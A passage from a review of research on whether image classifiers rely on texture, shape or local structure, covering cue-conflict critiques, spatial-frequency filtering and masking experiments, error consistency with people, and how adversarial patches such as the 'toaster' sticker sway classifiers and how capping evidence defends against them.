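Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict design:

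- Style transfer does not isolate texture. It also copies colours, contours and pieces of objects. In one of the images, a boat carries a "chair texture" that includes parts of chairs.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A CNN that averages its feature maps over the whole image will give more weight to whatever covers more of it.
- People answered by clicking icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

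Good evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) faded the background of the same images to white. Every model's shape bias rose steadily as the background faded, and the vision transformers reached 70% to 80%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. The mask did not change the object's shape, so the score partly measures how much texture the picture contains.

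Geirhos and colleagues had partly anticipated this with a control experiment in which they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker on these images, but people still chose shape. Style transfer therefore affects the size of the difference between people and CNNs but does not account for all of it.

It is harder to judge whether the icons caused the shape bias. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. These people still showed a substantial shape bias, which seems too strong for the icons to explain. However, a reanalysis by Hermann and colleagues found that this group had identified the texture correctly in only 14.2% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. People may be unable to ignore shape, or this group may not have recognised many of the textures.

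### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict between cues is the wrong thing to measure, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue without depending on it in ordinary photographs. They preferred to remove one cue and measure how much accuracy fell.

The researchers used 800 photographs, 50 from each of the 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to remove global shape, then used a 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, to remove local shape. A bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, smoothed away texture but kept strong edges. Texture here meant repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, a narrower definition than in the cue-conflict experiment. Greyscale conversion removed colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from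 written category names or pressed a "not clear" button.

The table gives the accuracy that each observer kept, as a share of its own accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| Observer | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
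| ConvNeXt V2 (a newer CNN) | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 97.7% |
| Swin (a transformer) | 90.6% | 92.4% | 71.3% | 94.1% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images with captions) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle, even though tiles that small preserve fur and other fine surface textures. It should have done well if it classified mainly by those textures. For 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, removing local shape hurt performance more than removing texture did. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls.

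The comparison is slightly biased against texture, though. Burgert and colleagues found that a typical setting of the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the networks' performance more. Shuffling also creates false edges along every tile border. The researchers acknowledge both problems and add that some of the newer networks may have trained on images altered in similar ways, which would make them look more robust.

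The scoring also put the networks at a disadvantage. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas a person only had to pick the right category. When Burgert and colleagues instead counted each network's most probable category as its answer, the older, standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, far less than people did. ConvNeXt V2, the best CNN on this test, kept 75%, almost the same as people.

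Burgert and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks trained on other kinds of images. Those trained on aerial and satellite photographs did depend heavily on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### What a ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape-bias score as well as the images. Suppose one network identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first identifies neither in 90% of images. In the test by Baker and colleagues, VGG-19 identified the shape five times and the texture four times, which would be a shape bias of 56%, but it identified neither in more than three-quarters of the images.

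For the same reason, a network's shape bias can rise just because it has become worse at recognising texture. One can check for this by reporting the two accuracies separately, as Hermann and colleagues did. In their most shape-biased network, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, so the increase in shape bias came partly from better shape recognition.

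Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each of the old images. The participants correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, they agreed with one another at 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If the shapes are that much easier to make out, some of the human score of 95.9% must reflect the quality of the images rather than a preference for shape.

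Another criticism is that the experiments limit networks to 16 categories. A network whose first choice is "rabbit" may be scored as answering "cat" because "rabbit" is not on the list. When CNNs chose from all 1,000 labels, they named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The restriction matters for understanding a network on its own, but it is easier to defend when comparing networks with people, who also had only 16 options.

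Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that removes the conflict between shape and texture. Its 6,000 source images cover 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and honeycomb. The shape images show the object's outer and inner contours in white on black. For the texture images, the researchers cut patches from the object's interior and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

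The network ranks all its labels by logit, and its sensitivity to a cue is

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r_i

where N is the number of images and r_i is the rank of the correct label for image i. A correct first choice adds 1 to the sum, a second place adds 0.5, and a hundredth place adds 0.01. Shape and texture each get a score of their own, so a network can be good at both or at neither.

| Network | Shape bias on cue conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
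|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Inception v3 (an older CNN) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| CMT-B (part CNN, part transformer) | 30% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture. The adversarially trained version looks far more shape-biased on the old test but is worse than the ordinary one at recognising either cue. CMT-B looks biased towards texture on the old test but has the highest shape sensitivity of the four on the new one. The new test can still detect a network's dependence on texture, since a CNN limited to patches 9 pixels wide scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

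### Disagreement among the critics

Kim and colleagues also criticize the method of Burgert and colleagues, which they say does not fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. They compared several tests on versions of ResNet-50 whose training, they argue, should have increased the use of shape. REFINED-BIAS showed the expected increase for every group of networks. The method of Burgert and colleagues and the test with white backgrounds did not show it in several groups, and for networks trained specifically to prefer shape, they showed either no change or a shift towards texture.

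That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that training on distorted textures makes a network use shape more, which is one of the things a test should determine. The complaint about ratios also applies less to Burgert and colleagues, who report each network's accuracy on the unaltered photographs alongside the share of that accuracy it kept. These accuracies are between 86% and 96%, so no network got a good score by doing badly on both the unaltered and the altered photographs.

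REFINED-BIAS tests shape on hourglasses and texture on strawberries, so it measures what a network can recognise when only one cue is present. It can't show which cue the network would use if an object had both. When Kim and colleagues tried categories with less distinctive shapes or textures, the expected increases were no longer statistically significant.

The best argument for keeping some form of cue conflict is that it shows which cue a model follows when the two disagree, which neither of the newer tests does. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), which Geirhos co-wrote, still uses the original images. It reports the share of images in which a model named either cue alongside the shape bias, and points out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it would otherwise have classified by texture.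 Even with this additional figure, shape-bias scores from different studies are hard to compare. AlexNet scored 43% in the original experiment, 28% when Hermann and colleagues tested it and 26% when Kim and colleagues did.

### Transformers and vision-language models

How human-like a newer model looks depends on the test. On the original cue-conflict images, a large CLIP model had a shape bias of about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model and answer questions in words. When these models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias averaged 62%, ranging from 53% to 74%, and they named one of the two cues in 79% of images. When they described the images freely, their shape bias averaged 64%. All of these models were well above ResNet-50's 22% and well below the human 96%.

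By rewording the prompt, Gavrikov and colleagues could move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named either the shape or the texture. The image network must therefore have passed on information about both cues, and the language model helped determine which one appeared in the answer. The study's models, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are several generations old, so its figures should not be applied to current models.

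When Burgert and colleagues removed cues one at a time, CLIP came within about three percentage points of people on every measure. The plain ViT, despite its long-range attention, lost about as much accuracy as a ResNet-50 with modern training when either kind of shape was missing, though it did somewhat better without texture or colour. On REFINED-BIAS, the plain ViT-B scored 0.72 for shape and 0.64 for texture, and Swin-B scored 0.80 and 0.75. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in versions of CLIP and in DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels or captions. The CLIP models had shown no clear preference on the old images.

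Training with language also seems to make smaller networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet, and found that networks trained with language guidance shifted markedly from texture towards shape. But DINOv2 prefers shape and was trained without language, so language can't be the only way to produce that preference.

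### Local structure as the better description

Much of what researchers called texture bias may be a reliance on local structure, such as short edges, corners, parts and repeated motifs, and too little on how these fit together. This would explain why VGG-19 and AlexNet gave the same labels to silhouettes after their parts were rearranged, and why the standard ResNet-50 could handle images cut into large shuffled tiles but not small ones. It also fits the cue-conflict images, where the "texture" of a bottle was many whole bottles packed together. Kim and colleagues found that networks that did better on the supposed shape cue in those images also tended to do better on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes, so the cue-conflict experiment may not have tested global shape properly.

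People can identify an object from its outline alone, which older CNNs such as VGG-19 could not do, but people don't always need the global shape. They kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the large tiles, because a dog's head is enough to identify a dog. Newer networks have narrowed the gap with people, at least on photographs.

Reliance on local structure would also explain the stickers better than reliance on fine texture does. Each small tile in the shuffling experiment was a sixth as wide as the image, and the plain sticker considered earlier was a fifth as wide as the sign. A sticker of that size hardly alters any fine texture, but it covers part of a letter and adds strong edges and corners at about the scale where the standard ResNet-50 was most vulnerable. However, shuffling disrupts the whole image, while a sticker leaves most of the sign untouched. For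 a sticker to fool the network, a few added edges would have to outweigh everything else in the image.

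## Experiments that filter or mask spatial frequencies

Shuffling tiles or swapping textures changes several properties of a picture at once, so critics could argue about what those experiments measured. Filtering or masking by spatial frequency is more selective, because an experimenter can remove every pattern finer than a chosen size, or mask one range of sizes with noise, and leave the rest of the picture alone. Results have given little support to the prediction that classifiers depend mainly on high frequencies, or to the prediction that people depend mainly on low ones. Both predictions follow from the idea that classifiers go by fine texture and people by overall shape.

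### Splitting an image in two

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns, each with a frequency, direction, strength and position. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split this sum at a radius r. Patterns of up to r cycles per image form the low part, x_l, and all finer ones form the high part, x_h, so the image is x = x_l + x_h. At r = 12, the low part of a CIFAR-10 photograph keeps 441 of the 1,024 terms in the sum.

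Their argument assumes that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image, x_l, whereas a CNN also responds to the high-frequency part, x_h. People supply the training labels, so the labels reflect x_l. But if something in x_h happens to correlate with the labels, the network can use it to lower its loss. An attacker who alters x_h can then change the network's answer without anybody noticing. On this account, the useful but fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues lie in the high frequencies.

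Haohan Wang and colleagues showed eight CIFAR-10 photographs, each split into low-frequency and high-frequency parts at r = 12. A ResNet-18 correctly labelled each original and its high-frequency part, in which a person can barely see anything. It mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. The researchers selected these eight photographs, so the examples show that a network can behave this way but not how often it does. They found far fewer such examples when they split images by a different mathematical method.

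They also trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on whole images. Guessing would give 10%.

| Radius r | Trained on the low part | Trained on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All of these networks labelled at least 93% of their own training images correctly, but the ones trained on the high part learned almost nothing that carried over to normal photographs. Those trained on the low part generalised far better, even at r = 4, where an image is little more than a few blobs. Networks trained on whole images also learn low frequencies first. After one pass through the data, one such network already labelled about 40% of the r = 4 versions correctly.

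The right-hand column probably understates how much information the high frequencies hold. A network trained only on fine detail first encounters strong coarse patterns in the test, and these may cause errors. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, their networks scored above 50% on high-pass images that are nearly invisible to people, and above 30% on low-pass images that look like simple globs of colour. So both ends of the spectrum contain information about the label that networks can learn to use.

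If a CIFAR-10 picture spans 3 degrees of a person's view, 12 cycles per image is 4 cycles per degree, which is in the range where human contrast sensitivity usually peaks. The patterns in x_h are therefore hard to see because they are too faint, not because they are too fine. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues had to rescale their high-pass images before the detail was visible. A network can compensate for faintness with larger weights.

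Object detectors also use both low and high frequencies. Haohan Wang and colleagues tested the detector RetinaNet on larger photographs, split at r = 128. Its score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 35.6% to 27.5% on the low-frequency part and to 10.7% on the high-frequency part. Some of the loss on the low-frequency part is unsurprising, since blurring makes small objects hard for people to see too. But in 1,684 images the detector did better on some objects once the fine detail was removed, and the researchers could not see why.

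### Adversarial changes are not confined to high frequencies

If networks rely on faint high-frequency patterns, attacks might consist mostly of such patterns. Yin and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they added a single striped pattern of fixed strength to every test image and recorded the error rate, repeating this for each frequency and direction. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had high error rates at all but the very lowest frequencies.

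They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. The changes that fooled the ordinary network were spread roughly evenly over the spectrum. They were therefore higher in frequency than photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies, but far from exclusively high-frequency. For an adversarially trained network, the changes were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum much like that of photographs.

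Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that which frequencies of an adversarial change most affect a network's output depends on the dataset. These frequencies were high for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet they were low to middling, even without adversarial training, and the same was true with other network designs, image sizes and attacks. In another experiment, they trained networks while randomly deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter made little difference except on CIFAR-10.

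The popular belief that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise may therefore come in large part from researchers' habit of experimenting on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) likewise reports that a standard ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did. The type of network matters too. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the middle and high frequencies of an adversarial image fooled CNNs, while the low and middle frequencies fooled transformers.

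Vision-language models are also vulnerable in more than one frequency band. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested PGD attacks on these models that were confined to either low or high frequencies and changed each pixel by at most 8/255. Both kinds were highly effective.

Frequency also doesn't fully describe what disturbs a network. Yin and colleagues made noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the fog in a standard set of corrupted images, then trained a network on pictures with this noise added. The training lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%. Although the strengths matched, the striped patterns that made up the noise did not line up to form something that looks like fog.

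### Why blurring is no general defence

Blurring an image or compressing it as a JPEG removes fine detail, and several groups have proposed one or the other as a defence against adversarial images. The filter helps against an attacker who does not expect it. Chen and colleagues removed the high frequencies from finished adversarial images that ordinary CNNs always got wrong, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to about 40% at the best setting. Accuracy was lower with more blur, which removed too much of the picture, and with less, which left too much of the attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering can effectively reduce the vulnerability of CNNs.

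That conclusion holds only if the attacker doesn't account for the filter. An attacker who does can look for changes that the filter doesn't remove, and there are many of these because an ordinary network is sensitive at nearly every frequency.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether reliance on low frequencies makes a network robust. They trained a ResNet-18 only on CIFAR-10 images stripped of everything finer than about 8 cycles per image. It classified 92% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.05% under a PGD attack. Under the same attack, an ordinary network classified none correctly and an adversarially trained network classified 51.7% correctly. The attack's energy had shifted mostly into the square of low frequencies that the low-frequency network had learned to use. Huang and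 colleagues conclude that white-box attacks concentrate on whatever frequencies a network relies on.

Haohan Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, meaning that neighbouring weights differ less abruptly. They smoothed an ordinary network's filters after training by adding to each weight a multiple of its neighbours, which works much like a built-in blur. At the strongest setting, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack, which suggests that smooth filters provide very little robustness by themselves.

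A defence against high-frequency changes can make a network more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. The latter two were much more accurate on images with fine noise, but in fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, their accuracy was 72% and 73%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. A blur strong enough to remove a large plain sticker would also remove most of the sign's lettering.

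### Masking one band at a time

Filtering shows what an observer can do with part of a picture, but it is less good at showing which part the observer normally uses. To find that out, vision scientists use critical band masking, which Harvey Fletcher invented to study hearing. The experimenter adds noise in one narrow band of frequencies and increases it until the observer fails at the task. If even strong noise in a band does not worsen performance, the observer was not relying on that band. The range of frequencies in which noise does worsen performance is called the observer's *channel*.

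Subramanian and colleagues applied the method to 14 people and 76 networks. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut their contrast to 20%, and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven octave-wide frequency bands. People and networks chose from the 16 categories of the cue-conflict experiment, and people had unlimited time. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to these results and took its width at half height as the channel's width.

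The human channel was 1.0 octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image, so it ran from about 28 to 56. Earlier experiments had found a similarly narrow channel for recognising letters. Such a narrow channel is surprising for recognising photographs of elephants and ovens, which have useful features of many sizes.

The networks' channels were between 2.3 and 6.0 octaves wide, which Subramanian and colleagues summarise as two to four times the human width, and they extended to both lower and higher frequencies than the human channel. The channel of a standard ResNet-50 peaks at almost the same frequency as the human one, about 39 cycles per image, but it is roughly four octaves wide, so it reaches from about 10 cycles per image up to the finest patterns the pixels can hold. Noise at 10 cycles per image looks like blotchy lighting, and people can recognise objects despite it.

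The one-octave estimate for humans is imprecise. The bands were an octave apart and the fitted peak falls between two of them, so the experiment could not have measured a channel much narrower than about one octave. Fitting a curve to each person separately gave an average of 1.4 octaves, and the networks' channels are still 1.6 to 4.2 times as wide as that. Subramanian and colleagues also point out that masking and filtering can give different results in people, so people may be able to recognise objects from bands outside the channel.

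Channel width is moderately linked to another difference between people and networks, shape bias, which is the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images. Networks with narrower channels had a higher shape bias, and width alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks. Width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%.

Subramanian and colleagues tested a series of ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Networks with more training were harder to fool, but their channels were wider and less like the human one. This result may depend partly on the choice of attack. The main test allowed changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, which is large. With a more usual limit of 4/255, the correlation between width and robustness disappeared, because even light adversarial training was enough to resist the weaker attack and the networks hardly differed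 in robustness.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, though their own data gave little reason to expect this. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, that steering networks towards the human channel did not make them more robust.

### Blurring makes a network's mistakes more human

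An observer's mistakes can say more about how it works than its accuracy does. Two observers who are both right 80% of the time may stumble over the same pictures or over entirely different ones. *Error consistency* measures this. If p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, then

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

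Here p_exp is the agreement expected if the observers' mistakes were unrelated. κ is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images, and are either both right or both wrong on 80, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. They share 10 of the 20 mistakes each makes, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

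Wolff and colleagues used this measure to re-examine the finding that Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, classifies them in a more human way than any ordinary classifier. Researchers had suspected that learning to generate images was the reason. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes the fine detail. So they blurred the input pictures for a large CLIP model, leaving its weights unchanged.

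The test was a benchmark of 17 experiments with distorted photographs, sketches, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which people had seen for 200 milliseconds each.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
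| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap between CLIP's error consistency with people and the average error consistency between two people. It also helped nearly all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tried. With blurring, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 without retraining. When the researchers used an optimiser to search for the filter that maximised error consistency, it found another low-pass filter, which scored 0.38.

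The fall in accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72 is part of the effect. A model that made no mistakes would have an error consistency (κ) of zero with everybody, so a model that outperforms people has to get worse to match them. But if the blur had caused mistakes at random, κ would have fallen, so CLIP's new mistakes must have been largely on pictures that people also found hard.

The shape-bias figure is harder to trust, because blur removes much of the texture from a cue-conflict image and so raises the score even if the network's preferences stay the same. Shape bias also kept rising with more blur, while error consistency peaked and then fell, so the two don't measure the same kind of similarity to people.

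Wolff and colleagues think this amount of blur works best because it imitates what the eye passes on in a brief glimpse. At 200 milliseconds, human contrast sensitivity has shifted so far towards coarse patterns that its curve resembles a plain blur. They used a published model of human sensitivity to calculate the curve for a 200-millisecond flash. The Gaussian blur that fitted it best had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the one that had maximised error consistency. When they used the human curve itself as the filter, CLIP scored 0.365, about as well as with the blur.

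The match is impressive, though the fit gives most weight to low frequencies, where photographs have most of their energy. It also treats a curve of detection thresholds as a filter, but these thresholds don't directly measure how strong clearly visible stripes look. The result applies to short glimpses of small pictures. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, partly because people then make too few mistakes to compare.

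Still, the experiment changes the interpretation of the earlier comparisons. People in the original cue-conflict experiment also saw each picture only briefly, while the networks received it unfiltered. Some of the difference in shape bias may therefore have come from differences in the visual information they received, before recognition began.

### "High" and "low" depend on the picture

Subramanian and colleagues found that people rely on patterns near 40 cycles per image. This seems to contradict the finding that CLIP was most human-like with a blur that leaves less than 5% of the contrast at that frequency.

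Viewing conditions can probably explain this. In a picture 3 degrees across, 40 cycles per image is 13 cycles per degree, which is hard to see in a fifth of a second. The people in the masking experiment had unlimited time and used their own computers, where the picture may well have looked larger. At 12 degrees across, the same pattern is 3.3 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity. No experiment has yet measured the human channel at several sizes and viewing times with these photographs, so the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image has not been shown to be a constant of human vision.

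Comparisons between datasets have the same problem. A CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles along a row of pixels. Nearly everything that Haohan Wang and colleagues called high-frequency would therefore count as low-frequency in an ImageNet photograph and fall below the human channel. Maiya and colleagues number their frequencies by the 64 patterns that fit an 8-by-8 block of pixels. Their lowest quarter includes patterns with two cycles per block, which is 56 cycles per image on a 224-pixel image, the top of the human channel. Attacks described as "high-frequency" in one study and "low-frequency" in another may therefore involve patterns of similar fineness.

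The masking results avoid this problem because people and networks saw the same photographs and the researchers measured both in cycles per image. They are the best evidence here about how the two differ. Networks use the middle frequencies that people use, as well as finer and coarser ones that people can do without. This doesn't fit a preference for fine detail, which would have shifted the networks' channels towards higher frequencies.

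Low spatial frequencies matter most for the stop sign, because the plain sticker considered earlier has most of its contrast well below the human channel. Noise at those frequencies disturbs ordinary classifiers more easily than it disturbs people, so a classifier could be vulnerable to a sticker without relying especially on fine texture. As with the shuffled tiles, though, the noise covered the whole picture, while a sticker covers only part of it.

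## Experiments with small patches that take over the output

Patch attacks test directly whether a change in one small area can outweigh everything else in the image.

### Two ways to limit an attacker

The faint attacks described earlier limit how much each pixel may change, while a patch attack limits the area. If m is a grid with 1s inside the patch and 0s outside, x is the photograph and p is the patch, the classifier receives

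x' = (1 − m) × x + m × p

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The patch replaces what was there, and its pixels can take any colour.

In the earlier arithmetic for a linear classifier, a strong change to a small area moved the score nearly as far as a faint change across the whole image. But a network that withstands the faint change may still be fooled by a patch, because a patch can put a strong, complete pattern in one place.

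### The toaster sticker

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would work in any scene. Each training step pasted the patch into random photographs at a random position, size and angle, then adjusted its pixels to make the target label more probable. In symbols, they looked for

p̂ = argmax_p E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target label, A pastes patch p into photograph x at location l after the rotation and scaling t, and E is the average over photographs, locations and transformations. Because of this averaging, the patch could not depend on any particular background.

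In Brown and colleagues' best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed patch designed to produce the label "toaster" on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

They also measured how a patch's success depended on its size, using five ImageNet networks and 400 photographs for each size. A patch trained with access to the networks had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, according to Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*. A patch disguised as a tie-dye pattern had to cover about 35%. An ordinary picture of a toaster did much worse than the trained patch, so the patch must have contained something that influenced the networks more than a real toaster does. The printed patch worked on a phone app that the attackers had not trained against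 only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Smaller patches can work if they are designed for a narrower set of conditions. Karmon and colleagues attacked a single network, Inception v3, with squares that covered 2% of the image and sat near a corner, away from the main object. When they made a patch for one photograph and one position, the network gave the target label in 91% of trials. These patches contained pixel values outside the range of a real picture, and moving one by a single pixel brought back the original label.

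The researchers then trained patches over many photographs and positions, as Brown and colleagues had done, and kept the pixel values within the normal range. On 100 new photographs, these patches produced the target label 74% of the time. Many looked like miniature versions of the target, with fur or eyes.

The patches that failed when moved probably relied on very fine patterns, since a shift of one pixel misaligns a fine speckle but barely changes a coarse shape. A sticker on a road sign can't rely on such patterns, because its alignment with the camera keeps changing as the camera moves. The patches that still worked when moved contained recognisable parts of objects.

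Success also depended heavily on the target. On photographs of bananas, the "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time and the "volcano" patch only 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball is easy to indicate with local detail, such as its stitching, while recognizing a volcano depends more on overall structure. They tried only 14 targets, so this is a guess, but it fits the evidence that CNNs rely on local structure.

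### How a small region can outweigh the rest

The mechanism is easy to see in BagNet, a network that Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters, which limits each unit's receptive field to a width of 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network scores each small window separately for every label, then averages the scores over the image. The windows' positions relative to one another don't affect the result.

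Such a network does better than one would expect. With 33-pixel windows, the correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel windows, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

The model's mistakes look like accidental patch attacks. It labelled a miniskirt "book jacket" because of prominent letters in the picture, and a cleaver "Granny Smith" because of some green cucumber. VGG-16 also got both pictures wrong. The letters and the cucumber are local evidence for the wrong object, not fine textures like fur or brickwork.

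Now take a classifier that averages evidence over 49 positions, as ResNet-50 does in its last stage, and suppose each position gives 4 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit". The averages are 4 and 1, and the label is "stop". A patch then takes over five positions and sets their evidence to 0 for "stop" and 40 for "speed limit":

stop = (44 × 4 + 5 × 0) / 49 ≈ 3.6

speed limit = (44 × 1 + 5 × 40) / 49 ≈ 5.0

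The label changes to "speed limit", with a probability of about 0.80 if these are the only two labels. Nine-tenths of the image still indicates a stop sign as strongly as before, so the patch hardly lowered the evidence for "stop". The patch worked because nothing limited how much evidence a single position could contribute to the average.

If the classifier caps the evidence at 10 per position, the average for "speed limit" is (44 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 49, or about 1.9, and the label stays "stop". The attacker would now need to control 12 positions, about a quarter of the image.

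The numbers are invented, but the share of window positions that the patch overlaps is realistic for a BagNet. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224-pixel image but overlaps about a ninth of all possible 33-pixel windows.

The more nearly an ordinary network adds up separate pieces of evidence, the better the example describes it. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking small squares of a photograph, first separately and then together. In a purely additive network, the effects of masking each square sum to the effect of masking them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks such as ResNet-152. The example is therefore exact for a BagNet, close for VGG-16 and only a rough guide for newer networks. A late unit in ResNet-50 can also respond to the whole image, so a patch may influence more than five positions in that network.

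The arithmetic also helps with a disagreement about why patches work. Brown and colleagues thought the patch captured the network's response because it was far more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues objected that when they computed which pixels to change to restore the right label, many were outside the patch, and in some images hardly any were inside it.

However, such a calculation finds where a small change would help, which may not be where the error came from. In the example, raising the evidence for "stop" by one unit helps equally at any of the 49 positions, even though only five of them caused the error. This weakens the objection but doesn't prove that Brown and colleagues were right.

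### Capping and masking the evidence

If a patch works by contributing too much local evidence, a defence can cap that evidence or remove it. Capping also lowers accuracy, by an amount that varied between experiments. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every piece of BagNet's evidence with a 0 or a 1, top-five accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points at some thresholds, which suggests that classifying ordinary photographs doesn't require the extreme values that a patch exploits. On CIFAR-10, *PatchGuard* (2020) reports that a cap of 15 lowered the accuracy of a BagNet with 33-pixel windows from 91.3% to 87.1%, and of one with 17-pixel windows from 85.4% to 73.3%.

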